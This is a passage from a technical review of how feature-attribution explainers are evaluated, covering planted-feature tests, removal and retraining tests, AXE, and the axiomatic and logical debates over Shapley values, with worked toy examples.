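v(S) = |S ∩ G| / |G|

which returns the fraction of the object's pixels G that are visible in the set S. This model cannot use anything but the object. But it has no layers or gradients, so it cannot serve to test Grad-CAM, and it contains none of the complications that make real networks hard to explain.

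### Whether planted features are too artificial

Critics also object that a watermark or a cartoon beak is unlike the evidence in a real X-ray. Real features are often faint, overlapping and correlated, and a model may combine hundreds of them, whereas a network trained with r = 0.5 depends on only one artefact. Hesse and colleagues accept that their birds do not represent natural images and recommend testing on natural images as well. They also tried more realistic backgrounds and textures, which made little difference. Other experiments, such as those in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), are somewhat more realistic because they place artificial lesions in brain scans.

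Defenders reply that the tests are easier than real use. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer that fails on simple additive models should not be expected to succeed on ordinary neural networks, which have more interactions. This is a reasonable presumption, but Lee and colleagues found an exception, which shows that a simple model can be harder to explain than a realistic one. In a test where some features cancel the effect of others, Integrated Gradients had an average error of 0.175 on the handmade network and 0.060 on networks trained to do the same task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the handmade network cancels features in a way that sets the gradient to exactly zero, while trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons.

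Good results are an even less reliable guide to performance elsewhere. An explainer that finds large watermarks may miss small ones, as SHAP's results show, and one that works on one architecture may do poorly on another. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a dry run on the data that developers care about. Before explaining the real model, developers would plant a known artefact in their own images, train a model that has to use it, and check that the explainer finds it. This removes much of the difference between the benchmark and the real task. The dry run still tests only artefacts that the developers thought of planting, although the explainer is meant to find the ones they didn't think of.

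## The view that important features are those whose removal changes the output

Planting a feature requires training a new model on altered data, so it can't directly test an explainer on a model already in use. Many researchers instead consider a feature important to a prediction if removing it changes the prediction. They replace the features an explainer ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. These removal tests need only the trained model, some inputs and the explainer's scores. They also don't rely on people's opinions of what looks reasonable, and Petsiuk and colleagues, cited by Nauta and colleagues, consider them fairer to the classifier for that reason.

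This view is hard to apply in practice because most models can't accept an input with missing features. An image classifier needs a number for every pixel, so "removing" a pixel means replacing it with black, grey, a blurred value or a random one. The choice of replacement can change which explainer scores best.

### The main tests

Pixel flipping, which Samek and colleagues formalised in 2016, removes features one after another, starting with the highest score. Let x⁽ᵏ⁾ be the input after k replacements. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average drop in the output over L steps:

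AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [ f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

A high AOPC means that the output fell early, as it should if the explainer put the important features first. Take the toy model 2x₁ + x₂ + 0·x₃ at (1, 3, 5) and replace removed features with zero. Ranking by gradient removes x₁ first, so the output goes from 5 to 3, 0 and 0, and AOPC is 3. Ranking by gradient times input removes x₂ first, so the output goes from 5 to 2, 0 and 0, and AOPC is 3.25. The constant wrong answer (0, 0, 1) ranks x₃ first. Removing x₃ leaves the output at 5, and AOPC is at most 2.

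The deletion score of Petsiuk and colleagues is the area under the same falling curve, so lower is better. For their insertion score, they start from a blank or blurred image, add the highest-ranked pixels first, and take the area under the rising curve, so higher is better.

For text, DeYoung and colleagues score a set of selected words R, called a rationale, with two differences:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

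sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Here f is the probability of the predicted class. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the selected words should lower that probability, and low sufficiency, because the selected words alone should support the prediction.

These tests use only the order of the scores or the set of top features. Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, also uses their size. It draws a random change I, subtracts it from the input, and compares the actual change in the output with the change that the scores predict:

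infidelity = E[ ( Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ]

Lower infidelity is better. On the toy model, the best explanation under infidelity differs from the best under pixel flipping, even when both replace features with zero. Setting x₂ to zero means I = (0, 3, 0), and the output falls by 3. The gradient correctly predicts 1 × 3 = 3. Gradient times input predicts 3 × 3 = 9, a squared error of 36, because its score already includes the feature's value and infidelity multiplies by that value again. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show more generally that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the order in which another ranks two explanations of the same prediction.

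### When either of two features would be enough

The model f = x₁ OR x₂ returns 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. At (1, 1), removing either input by setting it to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input is still 1. A test that removes one feature at a time therefore gives both features a score of zero, the same score it gives a feature the model ignores. Yet either input alone is enough to produce the output of 1, and removing both changes the output to 0.

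Real inputs often contain such backups. A review may call a film both "awful" and "unwatchable", and a photograph of a dog usually shows two ears.

Pixel flipping does reveal the pair's effect, but only at the second step. The output stays at 1 after the first removal and falls to 0 after the second, so whichever feature is removed first appears to have no effect and the other appears to determine the output alone. The rationale {x₁} has a perfect sufficiency of 0 and the worst possible comprehensiveness, also 0.

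No pair of scores can reduce infidelity to zero here. Suppose the test removes x₁, x₂ or both, each a third of the time. The output changes by 0, 0 and 1 respectively. The Shapley values, (½, ½), predict changes of ½, ½ and 1, which gives an infidelity of 1/6. The best possible scores are (⅓, ⅓), with an infidelity of 1/9, but they would be different if the test removed both features more often. Infidelity above zero can therefore mean that the scores are wrong or that the model's behaviour can't be expressed as a sum of feature scores.

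We can avoid the blind spot by removing every combination of features, as in calculating the exact Shapley value, but this is practical only when there are few features. Most tests remove features in a single order or try only a sample of the combinations.

### Damaged inputs and the choice of replacement

A photograph with a hundred black squares is unlike anything in a classifier's training data, so researchers call it out-of-distribution. If the classifier's output drops, the squares may have hidden the evidence, or the drop may be a reaction to an unfamiliar kind of image.

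Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the choice of replacement values affects deletion and insertion. They used more than 15 explainers to produce thousands of explanations for a network trained on ImageNet photographs, then scored them with 11 kinds of replacement, including zeros, averages, noise and shuffled patches. Under deletion, the ranking of the explainers changed greatly with the replacement. The ranking was much steadier under insertion, but for a bad reason. Insertion begins with an image made entirely of replacement values, and 80 per cent of the score came from images far from the training data. An explainer therefore scores well if it takes few steps to make the image resemble the training data. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from images that still resembled the training data.

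The ranking of explainers can change even without strange inputs. Picard and colleagues prove that even for a linear model, replacing features with zeros makes gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion optimal, while adding uniform noise makes the plain gradient and SmoothGrad optimal. Occlusion scores a feature or patch by covering it and recording the change in the output. The toy model shows why the ranking changes. Setting features to zero favoured gradient times input, but if "removing" a feature means lowering it by 1, the output falls by 2 for x₁ and by 1 for x₂, so the gradient gives the better order.

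A good replacement should remove information without making the input strange, and none of the 11 replacements did both well. Those that erased more information also pushed images further from the training data. Many weren't neutral, since the network confidently recognised some class in an image made entirely of the replacement.

Filling the removed region with realistic content from a generative model doesn't solve this. In a well-known example, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An explainer correctly highlights the snow, but the generator replaces it with more snow and the output barely changes, so the correct explanation fails the test. Picard and colleagues propose instead to compute an image that leaves the network's second-to-last layer at zero. This gave a better trade-off, but each network needs its own image, and the search isn't guaranteed to find the best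 one.

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule for models that read scanned documents. It replaces random parts of the input with each candidate replacement and keeps the candidate that reduces accuracy least. The rationale is that all candidates remove information, so any extra loss of accuracy probably comes from the strangeness of the altered input. For one model, the rule selected a special mask token for words and the average image for pictures. But a replacement may also reduce accuracy less because it leaves more information in place, and the rule does not separate these two causes.

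A replacement can also work for one class and fail for another. Suppose a classifier sorts machine recordings into "vibrating" and "still". Replacing the important stretch with zeros destroys the evidence for "vibrating", but in a still recording it supplies more of the same evidence, whatever the explainer highlighted. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, looked for this effect in four collections of time series, with two network architectures and five explainers. Their measure, the degradation score, removes features in both orders and averages the gap between the two curves:

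DS = 1/m · Σᵢ (output after removing the i least relevant − output after removing the i most relevant)

It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the explainer's order made no difference. The second curve controls for the damage that any replacement does, regardless of which inputs are replaced.

Zeros and local averages often produced the highest scores, but the replacements that worked best overall also tended to show the largest differences between classes. Averaging the scores can hide these differences. If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the mean is 0.5, although the test found nothing in the second class. Baer and colleagues subtract half the difference between the classes, which lowers the score in this example to 0. The correction exposes the problem but doesn't show whether the explainer or the replacement caused it. Baer and colleagues suspect the replacement, and cite an earlier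 study by Schlegel and colleagues in which, on most datasets, at most 60 per cent of the series changed their predicted label under any of 16 replacement strategies.

### Retraining and imputation

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It computes an attribution for every training and test input, replaces the top-scoring fraction of features in each, trains a new model on the altered data, and records the new model's accuracy. A large loss of accuracy counts in the explainer's favour. Because the new model was trained on altered inputs, their unfamiliarity can no longer explain the loss. When Hooker and colleagues ran the test, many popular explainers did no better than random scores.

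The new model, however, is different from the one the explainer explained. Suppose a table has three columns. The first two, x₁ and x₂, are always equal and each determines the label, while x₃ is noise. The trained model uses only x₁, so the correct attribution is (1, 0, 0). If ROAR removes x₁, the new model learns from x₂ and accuracy stays at 100 per cent, so the correct attribution appears worthless. An explainer that wrongly returns (½, ½, 0) does better when ROAR removes two columns per row, because removing both x₁ and x₂ reduces accuracy to chance. The correct attribution ties x₂ and x₃ for second place, so ROAR may remove x₃ instead and leave x₂ to predict the label.

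Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace ROAR's poor results to this kind of leftover information. They write the test's hidden assumption as

I(all features; y) ≫ 0, but I(features left after removal; y) ≈ 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much the features reveal about the label y. The assumption holds only if the model used everything in the data that was useful, which training does not guarantee.

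They also identify a problem with how ROAR handles negative scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so strongly negative features stay in the input. A feature usually gets a negative score because it supports another class, but it may still contain information about the right one. It can even get a negative score when it raises the model's internal score for the right class. For example, if a string in the sky adds 1 to the internal score for "kite" and 2 to the internal scores for all other classes, the probability of "kite" falls. Once the positive features are removed, a retrained model can learn to recognise kites by the string.

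Their remedy is to keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest and retrain, so that high accuracy counts in the explainer's favour. On three image datasets with 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random under ROAR. When Cai and colleagues kept the top pixels instead, Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets. In the three-column table, this version of the test correctly accepts the attribution (1, 0, 0). But it also accepts (0, 1, 0), which credits a column the original model never used, because a new model can learn just as well from x₂.

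A faster variant reduces this problem by freezing the network and retraining only its last layer, so that a feature the network never learned to extract is less likely to become useful. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, it runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. On ImageNet, it gave Integrated Gradients a clear advantage over random scores for a convolutional network and almost none for a transformer. Cai and colleagues attribute the second result to weaknesses of Integrated Gradients, such as contributions that cancel along its straight path. For example, Integrated Gradients gives both features of f = (x₁ − x₂)² a score of zero at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. This explanation is plausible, but the argument is somewhat circular. They had treated the success of Integrated Gradients on the small datasets as a sign that the test works, because that explainer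 has theoretical support, and then treated its failure on the transformer as a fault of the explainer.

In 2022, Rong and colleagues introduced ROAD (Remove And Debias), which avoids retraining. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This process, called imputation, makes the holes hard to see, so their outline is less likely to reveal the class, as the dog-shaped holes did. It also keeps the image closer to the training data, although the averages may retain some of the information that was meant to be removed. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), finds that results from popular measures, including ROAD, still vary a good deal with the model, the dataset and the number of training epochs.

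### AXE and prediction from real data

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, do away with altered inputs altogether. They hold that a good explanation helps people predict what the model will do, so the features it names should predict the model's output on real data. Their framework, AXE, works as follows:

1. For an input x, take the n features with the largest absolute scores.
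2. Reduce the whole dataset to those features.
3. Find the k rows closest to x and look up what the model predicted for them.
4. Check whether the majority prediction matches the model's prediction for x.

The AXE score is the share of inputs for which the prediction made from neighbours matches the model's. In one example, the data form four clusters around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model returns 1 whenever the first feature is positive. For a point at (2, 2), the nearest neighbours on the first feature all have the prediction 1, so an explanation that names this feature scores about 1.0. Neighbours on the second feature have mixed predictions, so naming that feature scores about 0.5. A removal test that adds noise to the named feature does badly here, because small noise doesn't change the prediction whichever feature it affects, and noise large enough to cross the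 boundary often creates points that are unlike the data.

AXE also handles the OR model well. If all four input combinations are equally common, every row with x₁ = 1 has the output 1, and so does every row with x₂ = 1. At (1, 1), AXE gives a full score to an explanation that names either feature, whereas removing one feature at a time gives both features zero importance.

The main experiment uses an attack by Slack and colleagues, which builds models that use a protected feature, such as race, for real people but switch to a harmless "foil" feature when an input looks artificial. LIME and SHAP query such a model with artificial inputs, so they report the foil. Rawal and colleagues wrote explanations by hand that named either the protected feature or a foil, and checked which ones each test rated higher across ten combinations of model and data. AXE rated the explanations naming the protected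 feature higher in all ten. A test that perturbs the important feature failed to do so in three, and one that perturbs the unimportant features failed in seven.

This is strong evidence that the damaged-input problem is real. AXE avoids that problem, but it measures something other than what the model uses. In the earlier table, x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the model uses only x₁. An explanation that names x₂ still gets a perfect AXE score, because x₂ predicts the output perfectly. Changing x₂ alone would have exposed the mistake, because the output would have stayed the same. Similarly, if a lender's model discriminated by race and postcode matched race exactly in the data, an explanation that attributed the decisions to postcode would also get a perfect AXE score.

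The experiment shows a milder form of this. Explanations naming features that played no part in the decisions still scored between 0.53 and 0.79, and foils scored between 0.68 and 0.77. Correlation and an uneven split between the two predictions may each explain part of this, since always guessing the more common prediction is right more than half the time. AXE succeeded because the protected feature scored at least 0.95, and a foil more closely correlated with that feature would narrow the gap.

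In the follow-up *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply AXE to sets of models that make similar predictions in different ways. They state that it can distinguish models whose predictions differ. It can't distinguish models whose predictions are the same on every row, because it uses only a model's predictions. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout the data, AXE would accept an explanation naming either feature for both the model 3x₁ and the model 3x₂. AXE is closest to a version of sufficiency that uses only real data, and it is better suited to forecasting a model's decisions than to finding their cause.

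### How far the tests agree

Baer (2025) notes in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* that removal tests and tests with planted features measure different things. The removal test Average Drop performed poorly when checked against the known shapes of Domeniconi and colleagues, although one would expect the two kinds of test to agree, since a model that needs a feature should do worse without it.

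The tests don't always agree with each other either. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found early on that several popular measures correlate weakly, and that an explainer that ranks at the top under one measure often ranks at the bottom under another. Two larger comparisons from 2026 are more detailed and somewhat more encouraging.

Saifullah and colleagues ran 13 explainers on four document models and eight datasets, and correlated the rankings from each pair of tests. AOPC, sufficiency and the area between the two removal curves agreed strongly. So did two tests that correlate scores with changes in the output: Faithfulness Correlation, which removes random groups of features, and Faithfulness Estimate, which removes them in order. Another correlation test, Sensitivity-n, agreed moderately with these, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity agreed with none of them. It gave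 nearly all the explainers almost the same score, as did Monotonicity, a yes-or-no test that nearly every explainer failed because the slightest noise in the curve causes a failure.

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, scored image explainers on three datasets and two networks. Thirteen of the explainer versions they tested have results for both networks, and the average scores of those thirteen have the following rank correlations with deletion.

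| Test | Rank correlation with deletion |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate | 0.93 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.79 |
| Insertion | 0.78 |
| Monotonicity Correlation | 0.08 |

Even metrics that correlate strongly can rank the same explainer very differently. The absolute gradient came last of the 13 explainers on deletion and sixth on insertion. Monotonicity Correlation, which correlates the ranks of scores and output changes, differs from the other metrics in both studies. Saifullah and colleagues found only a weak correlation between it and Faithfulness Estimate. In Kavak and Wachinger's results, gradient times input came first on Monotonicity Correlation but eighth on deletion.

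Agreement among the main tests is only partly reassuring, because they share their replacement values. Kavak and Wachinger always replace removed pixels with the average colour of the training images. Their winning explainer averages Integrated Gradients over random-noise baselines, whose mean is a mid-grey, while the version with a black baseline came twelfth of 13 on deletion. Part of that gap may reflect how well each baseline matches the test's replacement colour. Integrated Gradients similarly did far better with a grey baseline than a black one on the grey scenes of Arras and colleagues. Saifullah and colleagues use the same replacements in the tests as in the explainers, and find occlusion the most faithful. Occlusion ranks features by how much the output changes when that replacement covers them, which gives it an advantage in a test that makes the same substitution. A study that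 varied the replacement, as Picard and colleagues did, would probably find less agreement.

Rawal and colleagues point out that for any test of this kind, one can construct an explainer that is optimal by definition. If the test adds random noise near the input and squares the errors, the optimal explainer is a form of LIME, which becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks. Some researchers now optimise for the test directly. For example, *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explainer to get good deletion and insertion scores. Cai and colleagues cite Wang and Wang's warning that such optimisation finds the sequence of removals that changes the output most, which need not be the features behind the original prediction. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that tests can also penalise an explainer because its scores lead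 the test to remove a different amount of information, and corrects for the expected loss.

Critics add that removal tests count suppressor variables as important, even though these features only help a model cancel noise in other features. Whether this is a fault depends on how "important" is defined.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between tests comes from different definitions of "accurately represents the model", not from measurement error. The phrase leaves open which altered inputs to compare, which responses count in an explanation's favour and how to combine them, and each test makes these choices differently. The explanation's intended use has to justify the choices. Their example is American lending law, which requires a creditor that refuses a loan to state its principal reasons. Suppose a bank's model would reject an applicant for either a low income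 or a recent default, and the applicant has both. Removing either reason alone doesn't change the refusal, so a bank that chose its reasons by that test would find none to state.

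## The view that correctness must be proved from a formal definition

Some researchers would rather define a correct explanation formally and prove that an explainer produces it than rely on tests like the bank's. Two groups work this way and reach conflicting results. One derives Shapley values or Integrated Gradients from axioms, which are general rules for dividing a prediction fairly among the features. The other uses logic to find the facts that guarantee the prediction.

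A small loan model is enough to show the conflict. Suppose another bank approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor or has no recent default. Let x₁ = 1 stand for a guarantor, x₂ = 1 for a recent default and an output of 1 for approval:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ OR NOT x₂

The bank refuses only applicants with no guarantor and a default, (0, 1). An applicant with a guarantor and a default, (1, 1), gets the loan. The question is how much each fact contributed to that approval.

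### Deriving an explainer from axioms

Sarpong and Commey state the four axioms behind Shapley values for a value function v, shifted so that the empty set has value zero.

- Completeness: the scores add up to the value of the full set of features.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets a score of zero.
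- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two other value functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Shapley proved in 1953 that only one formula satisfies all four. For the loan model, let v(S) be the average output when we know only the features in S, and suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common.

| What we know | Applicants still possible | Average output |
|---|---|---|
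| Nothing | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | (1,0), (1,1) | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | (0,1), (1,1) | 1/2 |
| x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | (1,1) | 1 |

With two features there are two orders in which to learn the facts, and the Shapley value averages over them:

φ₁ = ½ · [(1 − 3/4) + (1 − 1/2)] = 3/8

φ₂ = ½ · [(1/2 − 3/4) + (1 − 1)] = −1/8

The scores add up to 1/4, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average of 3/4.

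We can follow the uniqueness proof on the same numbers. After subtracting 3/4, the four values are 0, 1/4, −1/4 and 1/4. Any value function is a weighted sum of simple games, each of which has value 1 if every feature in a given group is present and 0 otherwise. Here the weights are 1/4 for the group {x₁}, −1/4 for {x₂} and 1/4 for {x₁, x₂}. The axioms allow only one attribution for each simple game. Features outside the group are dummies and get 0, while symmetry and completeness require the members to share the value equally. By linearity, the attributions for the full function are the weighted sums of these, so x₁ gets 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 and x₂ gets −1/4 + 1/8 = −1/8.

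Integrated Gradients has its own axioms, which apply to models with gradients. It shares completeness, linearity and a version of symmetry with the Shapley value, and adds implementation invariance and two sensitivity conditions. The first requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The second requires a score of zero for any feature the model does not depend on. The plain gradient fails the first condition where the output has saturated. For the function min(x, 1) at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is zero, while Integrated Gradients gives a score of 1. As Sarpong and Commey note, the formula matches an older rule from economics, the Aumann–Shapley method of sharing costs, and several sets of axioms each determine it uniquely among methods that integrate along a path.

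On this view, an explainer is correct if it can be proved to satisfy the axioms, and no dataset can overturn that proof. But the proof depends on a prior choice of value function or baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where Integrated Gradients returns (½, ½) with the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with the baseline (1, 0). Both answers satisfy every axiom. Other researchers choose value functions that follow correlations in the data. Impossibility theorems also limit what complete and linear explainers can reveal.

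### Explanations that guarantee the prediction

The logical approach doesn't divide anything up. An abductive explanation answers the question "Why this prediction?" with a set of features whose values guarantee it. Formally, a set A is sufficient at the input x if

for every input z: if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in A, then f(z) = f(x)

and A is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and no smaller part of it is. A contrastive explanation answers "Why not another prediction?" It is a smallest set of features that can change the prediction if we let them vary and hold the rest fixed. For models with numerical outputs, the definitions allow a tolerance, so that small changes in the output don't count.

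The two kinds of explanation determine each other. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one, since otherwise the features that guarantee the prediction could stay fixed while changing other features changed the prediction. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets of features that overlap every contrastive explanation, and vice versa.

A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. Because of the overlap, contrastive explanations give the same division. This definition solves the problem of the applicant who was refused a loan by the first bank for both a low income and a recent default. Each fact alone guarantees refusal, so there are two abductive explanations, {income} and {default}. The only contrastive explanation is the pair, because both facts would have to change to reverse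 the decision. Both facts are therefore relevant, and the bank has two reasons to state.

Relevance depends on the input as well as the model. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use a model that returns x₂ when x₁ = 1 and x₃ when x₁ = 0. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, the only abductive explanation is {x₁, x₂}, and x₃ is irrelevant. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1, and x₃ is relevant because {x₂, x₃} is also sufficient: it determines the output whatever x₁ is.

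### Irrelevant features with scores, relevant features without

At (1, 1) in the second bank's model, having a guarantor is enough for approval with or without a default, so the only abductive explanation is {x₁}. The only contrastive explanation is also {x₁}, since losing the guarantor would lead to a refusal and clearing the default would change nothing. The default is therefore irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is −1/8.

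Huang and Marques-Silva came across such cases while comparing the SHAP tool's estimates with exact Shapley values, on models simple enough to allow exact calculation. The two rankings of features almost never matched. They then compared the exact values with the abductive explanations and found that some irrelevant features had nonzero scores, some relevant features had scores of zero, and some irrelevant features ranked above relevant ones. A follow-up paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), proved that functions with these problems exist for every number of features above two or three, so the problems aren't confined to tiny models.

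In the loan model, the relevant feature has the larger score, but *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model in which the relevant feature has a score of zero. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. At (1, 1), the relevant feature is x₁, because x₁ = 1 alone guarantees the output of 1.

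| What we know | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 5/4 |
| x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | 1 |

φ₁ = ½ · [(1 − 3/4) + (1 − 5/4)] = 0

φ₂ = ½ · [(5/4 − 3/4) + (1 − 1)] = 1/4

x₂ receives the whole difference from the average, even though it cannot affect the output while x₁ stays at 1. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) replaces the outputs −1/2 and 3/2 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, which makes the scores 0 for x₁ and α for x₂. Setting α = 100 therefore gives x₂ a score of 100 without changing any output where x₁ = 1.

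One objection is that these outputs are contrived. Some of the published examples are classifiers with classes named 0, 1, 4 and 7, and averaging class names makes little sense. But the problem also occurs when the outputs are only 0 and 1, so that the average is simply the share of inputs with output 1. One of the Boolean functions in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* is

(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND x₃ AND NOT x₄) OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄)

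At (0, 0, 1, 1) the model returns 0, and the abductive explanations are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₄}. Computed over all 16 sets of features, the Shapley value is exactly 0 for x₄, which is relevant, and 1/12 for x₃, which is irrelevant. Létoffé and colleagues also give a continuous model in which the only relevant feature has a Shapley value of 0.

### The defence of ordinary Shapley values

The score of −1/8 for the default nevertheless correctly describes average outputs. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes SHAP's value function as the average output when only some features are known. If we learn about the recent default first, the chance of approval falls from 3/4 to 1/2. If we already know about the guarantor, learning about the default changes nothing. The average of these two changes, −1/4 and 0, is −1/8. A loan officer might well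 say that the default counted against the applicant but the guarantor outweighed it.

The zero in the stronger counterexample has a similar explanation. Learning x₁ = 1 first raises the average output by 1/4, and learning it after x₂ lowers the average by 1/4, so the two effects cancel. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a feature with no effect, but it also allows a zero for a feature whose effects cancel. It doesn't require a zero for the default in the loan model, because learning the default first changes the average. The counterexamples therefore violate none of the axioms.

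They do show that a common way of reading the scores is wrong. Huang and Marques-Silva take from earlier work on Shapley explanations the rule that a score of zero means no contribution, and many users read SHAP rankings that way. A person who checks only the highest-ranked features would examine x₂ and overlook the one feature that determines the output. The defence shows that the scores correctly answer a question about averages, but they are the wrong scores for an applicant who wants to know what would have to change for the bank to refuse the loan.

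Published reactions to the criticism vary. Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who acknowledge it but keep using SHAP because it has proved effective and contributed to discoveries in science and business. They reply that "rigor cannot be established by popularity" and want the main conclusions of the many papers that rely on SHAP reassessed. That demand seems too broad, because the criticism doesn't affect papers that used SHAP to describe shifts in the average prediction. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper about explaining the answers to database queries, accepts that the SHAP score has theoretical drawbacks and suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value that might address them.

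### A different value function

The critics now blame the value function alone, and no longer Shapley values (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024, *Towards trustable SHAP scores*). An average over all inputs includes regions that have nothing to do with the prediction, such as the half of the model where x₁ = 0, and outputs there can shift the scores by any amount. In their view, switching to a single baseline doesn't help. In the loan model, a baseline of (0, 0) gives scores of ½ and −½, so the irrelevant default now looks as important as the guarantor.

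They want a value function with three properties. A feature should score zero if and only if it is irrelevant. Renaming the classes should not change the scores. And the method should work when the classes are names and not numbers. Their replacement has all three:

v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise

The idea comes from the study of voting power, where a group of voters either wins or loses and a voter has power by turning losing groups into winning ones. A feature now earns credit only when adding it to a set completes a guarantee. For the loan model at (1, 1):

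| Fixed features | Prediction guaranteed? | New value |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 |
| x₁ | Yes | 1 |
| x₂ | No | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | Yes | 1 |

φ₁ = ½ · [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1

φ₂ = ½ · [(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0

The guarantor gets all the credit and the default gets none. The two features in the counterexample with outputs of −1/2 and 3/2 also get scores of 1 and 0. In the four-feature Boolean function, x₂ gets 2/3, x₁ and x₄ get 1/6 each, and x₃ gets 0. These scores are still Shapley values, so they satisfy all four axioms. The dispute is therefore about whether a feature's score should measure its contribution to the average output or to a guarantee.

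However, the new scores can't be negative, so they can't show that the default counted against the applicant. They also give little information about the size of each input's effect. For the toy model 2x₁ + x₂ + 0·x₃ at (1, 3, 5), with no tolerance, we have to fix both x₁ and x₂ to guarantee an output of 5. The new scores are (½, ½, 0), which correctly exclude x₃ but don't help to decide whether x₁ or x₂ matters more. A guarantee must also hold for every possible combination of values, including those that never occur. A set of fixed inputs counts as insufficient if a single absurd combination breaks the guarantee, so the logical definition has a problem similar to the one that damaged inputs cause in removal tests.

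Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, address part of this by giving credit for partial guarantees. Their scores, called AxFi, count how many inputs with a different prediction a set of fixed features rules out, looking only at inputs that differ from the original in a minimal set of features. For each contrastive explanation Y, let w(Y) be the number of changed inputs that belong to it. Its features share that number equally, and the score of feature j is

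φⱼ = (1/n) · Σ w(Y) / |Y|

where the sum runs over the contrastive explanations that contain j, and n is the number of all contrastive explanations. In their example, a model has three features and any two of them guarantee the prediction, so the all-or-nothing value function gives each a score of 1/3. The three contrastive explanations are {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}, with 1, 4 and 2 changed inputs. AxFi gives x₁ a score of 5/6, x₂ a score of 1/2 and x₃ a score of 1, because fixing x₃ helps to exclude six of the seven changed inputs.

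### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

Marques-Silva and colleagues wrote a tool called nuSHAP to try the new scores on ordinary models. It adds the features in many random orders and records which feature completes the guarantee each time. Checking a true guarantee is too slow for most models, so the tool checks a sample of inputs instead. A set of features passes if no input in the sample has the same values for those features but a different prediction. To make the comparison fair, nuSHAP reused the inputs that the SHAP tool had generated.

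They compared the top five features under both tools for 50 predictions on each of ten tabular datasets and for 20 MNIST images of handwritten digits. Their measure, rank-biased overlap, runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the first few ranks. The table below shows some of the results, with SHAP's features ranked by the absolute value of their scores. Létoffé and colleagues report the same figures in their 2026 overview.

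| Dataset | Features | Mean overlap | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Mux6 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.31 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Spambase | 57 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Coil2000 | 85 | 0.08 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

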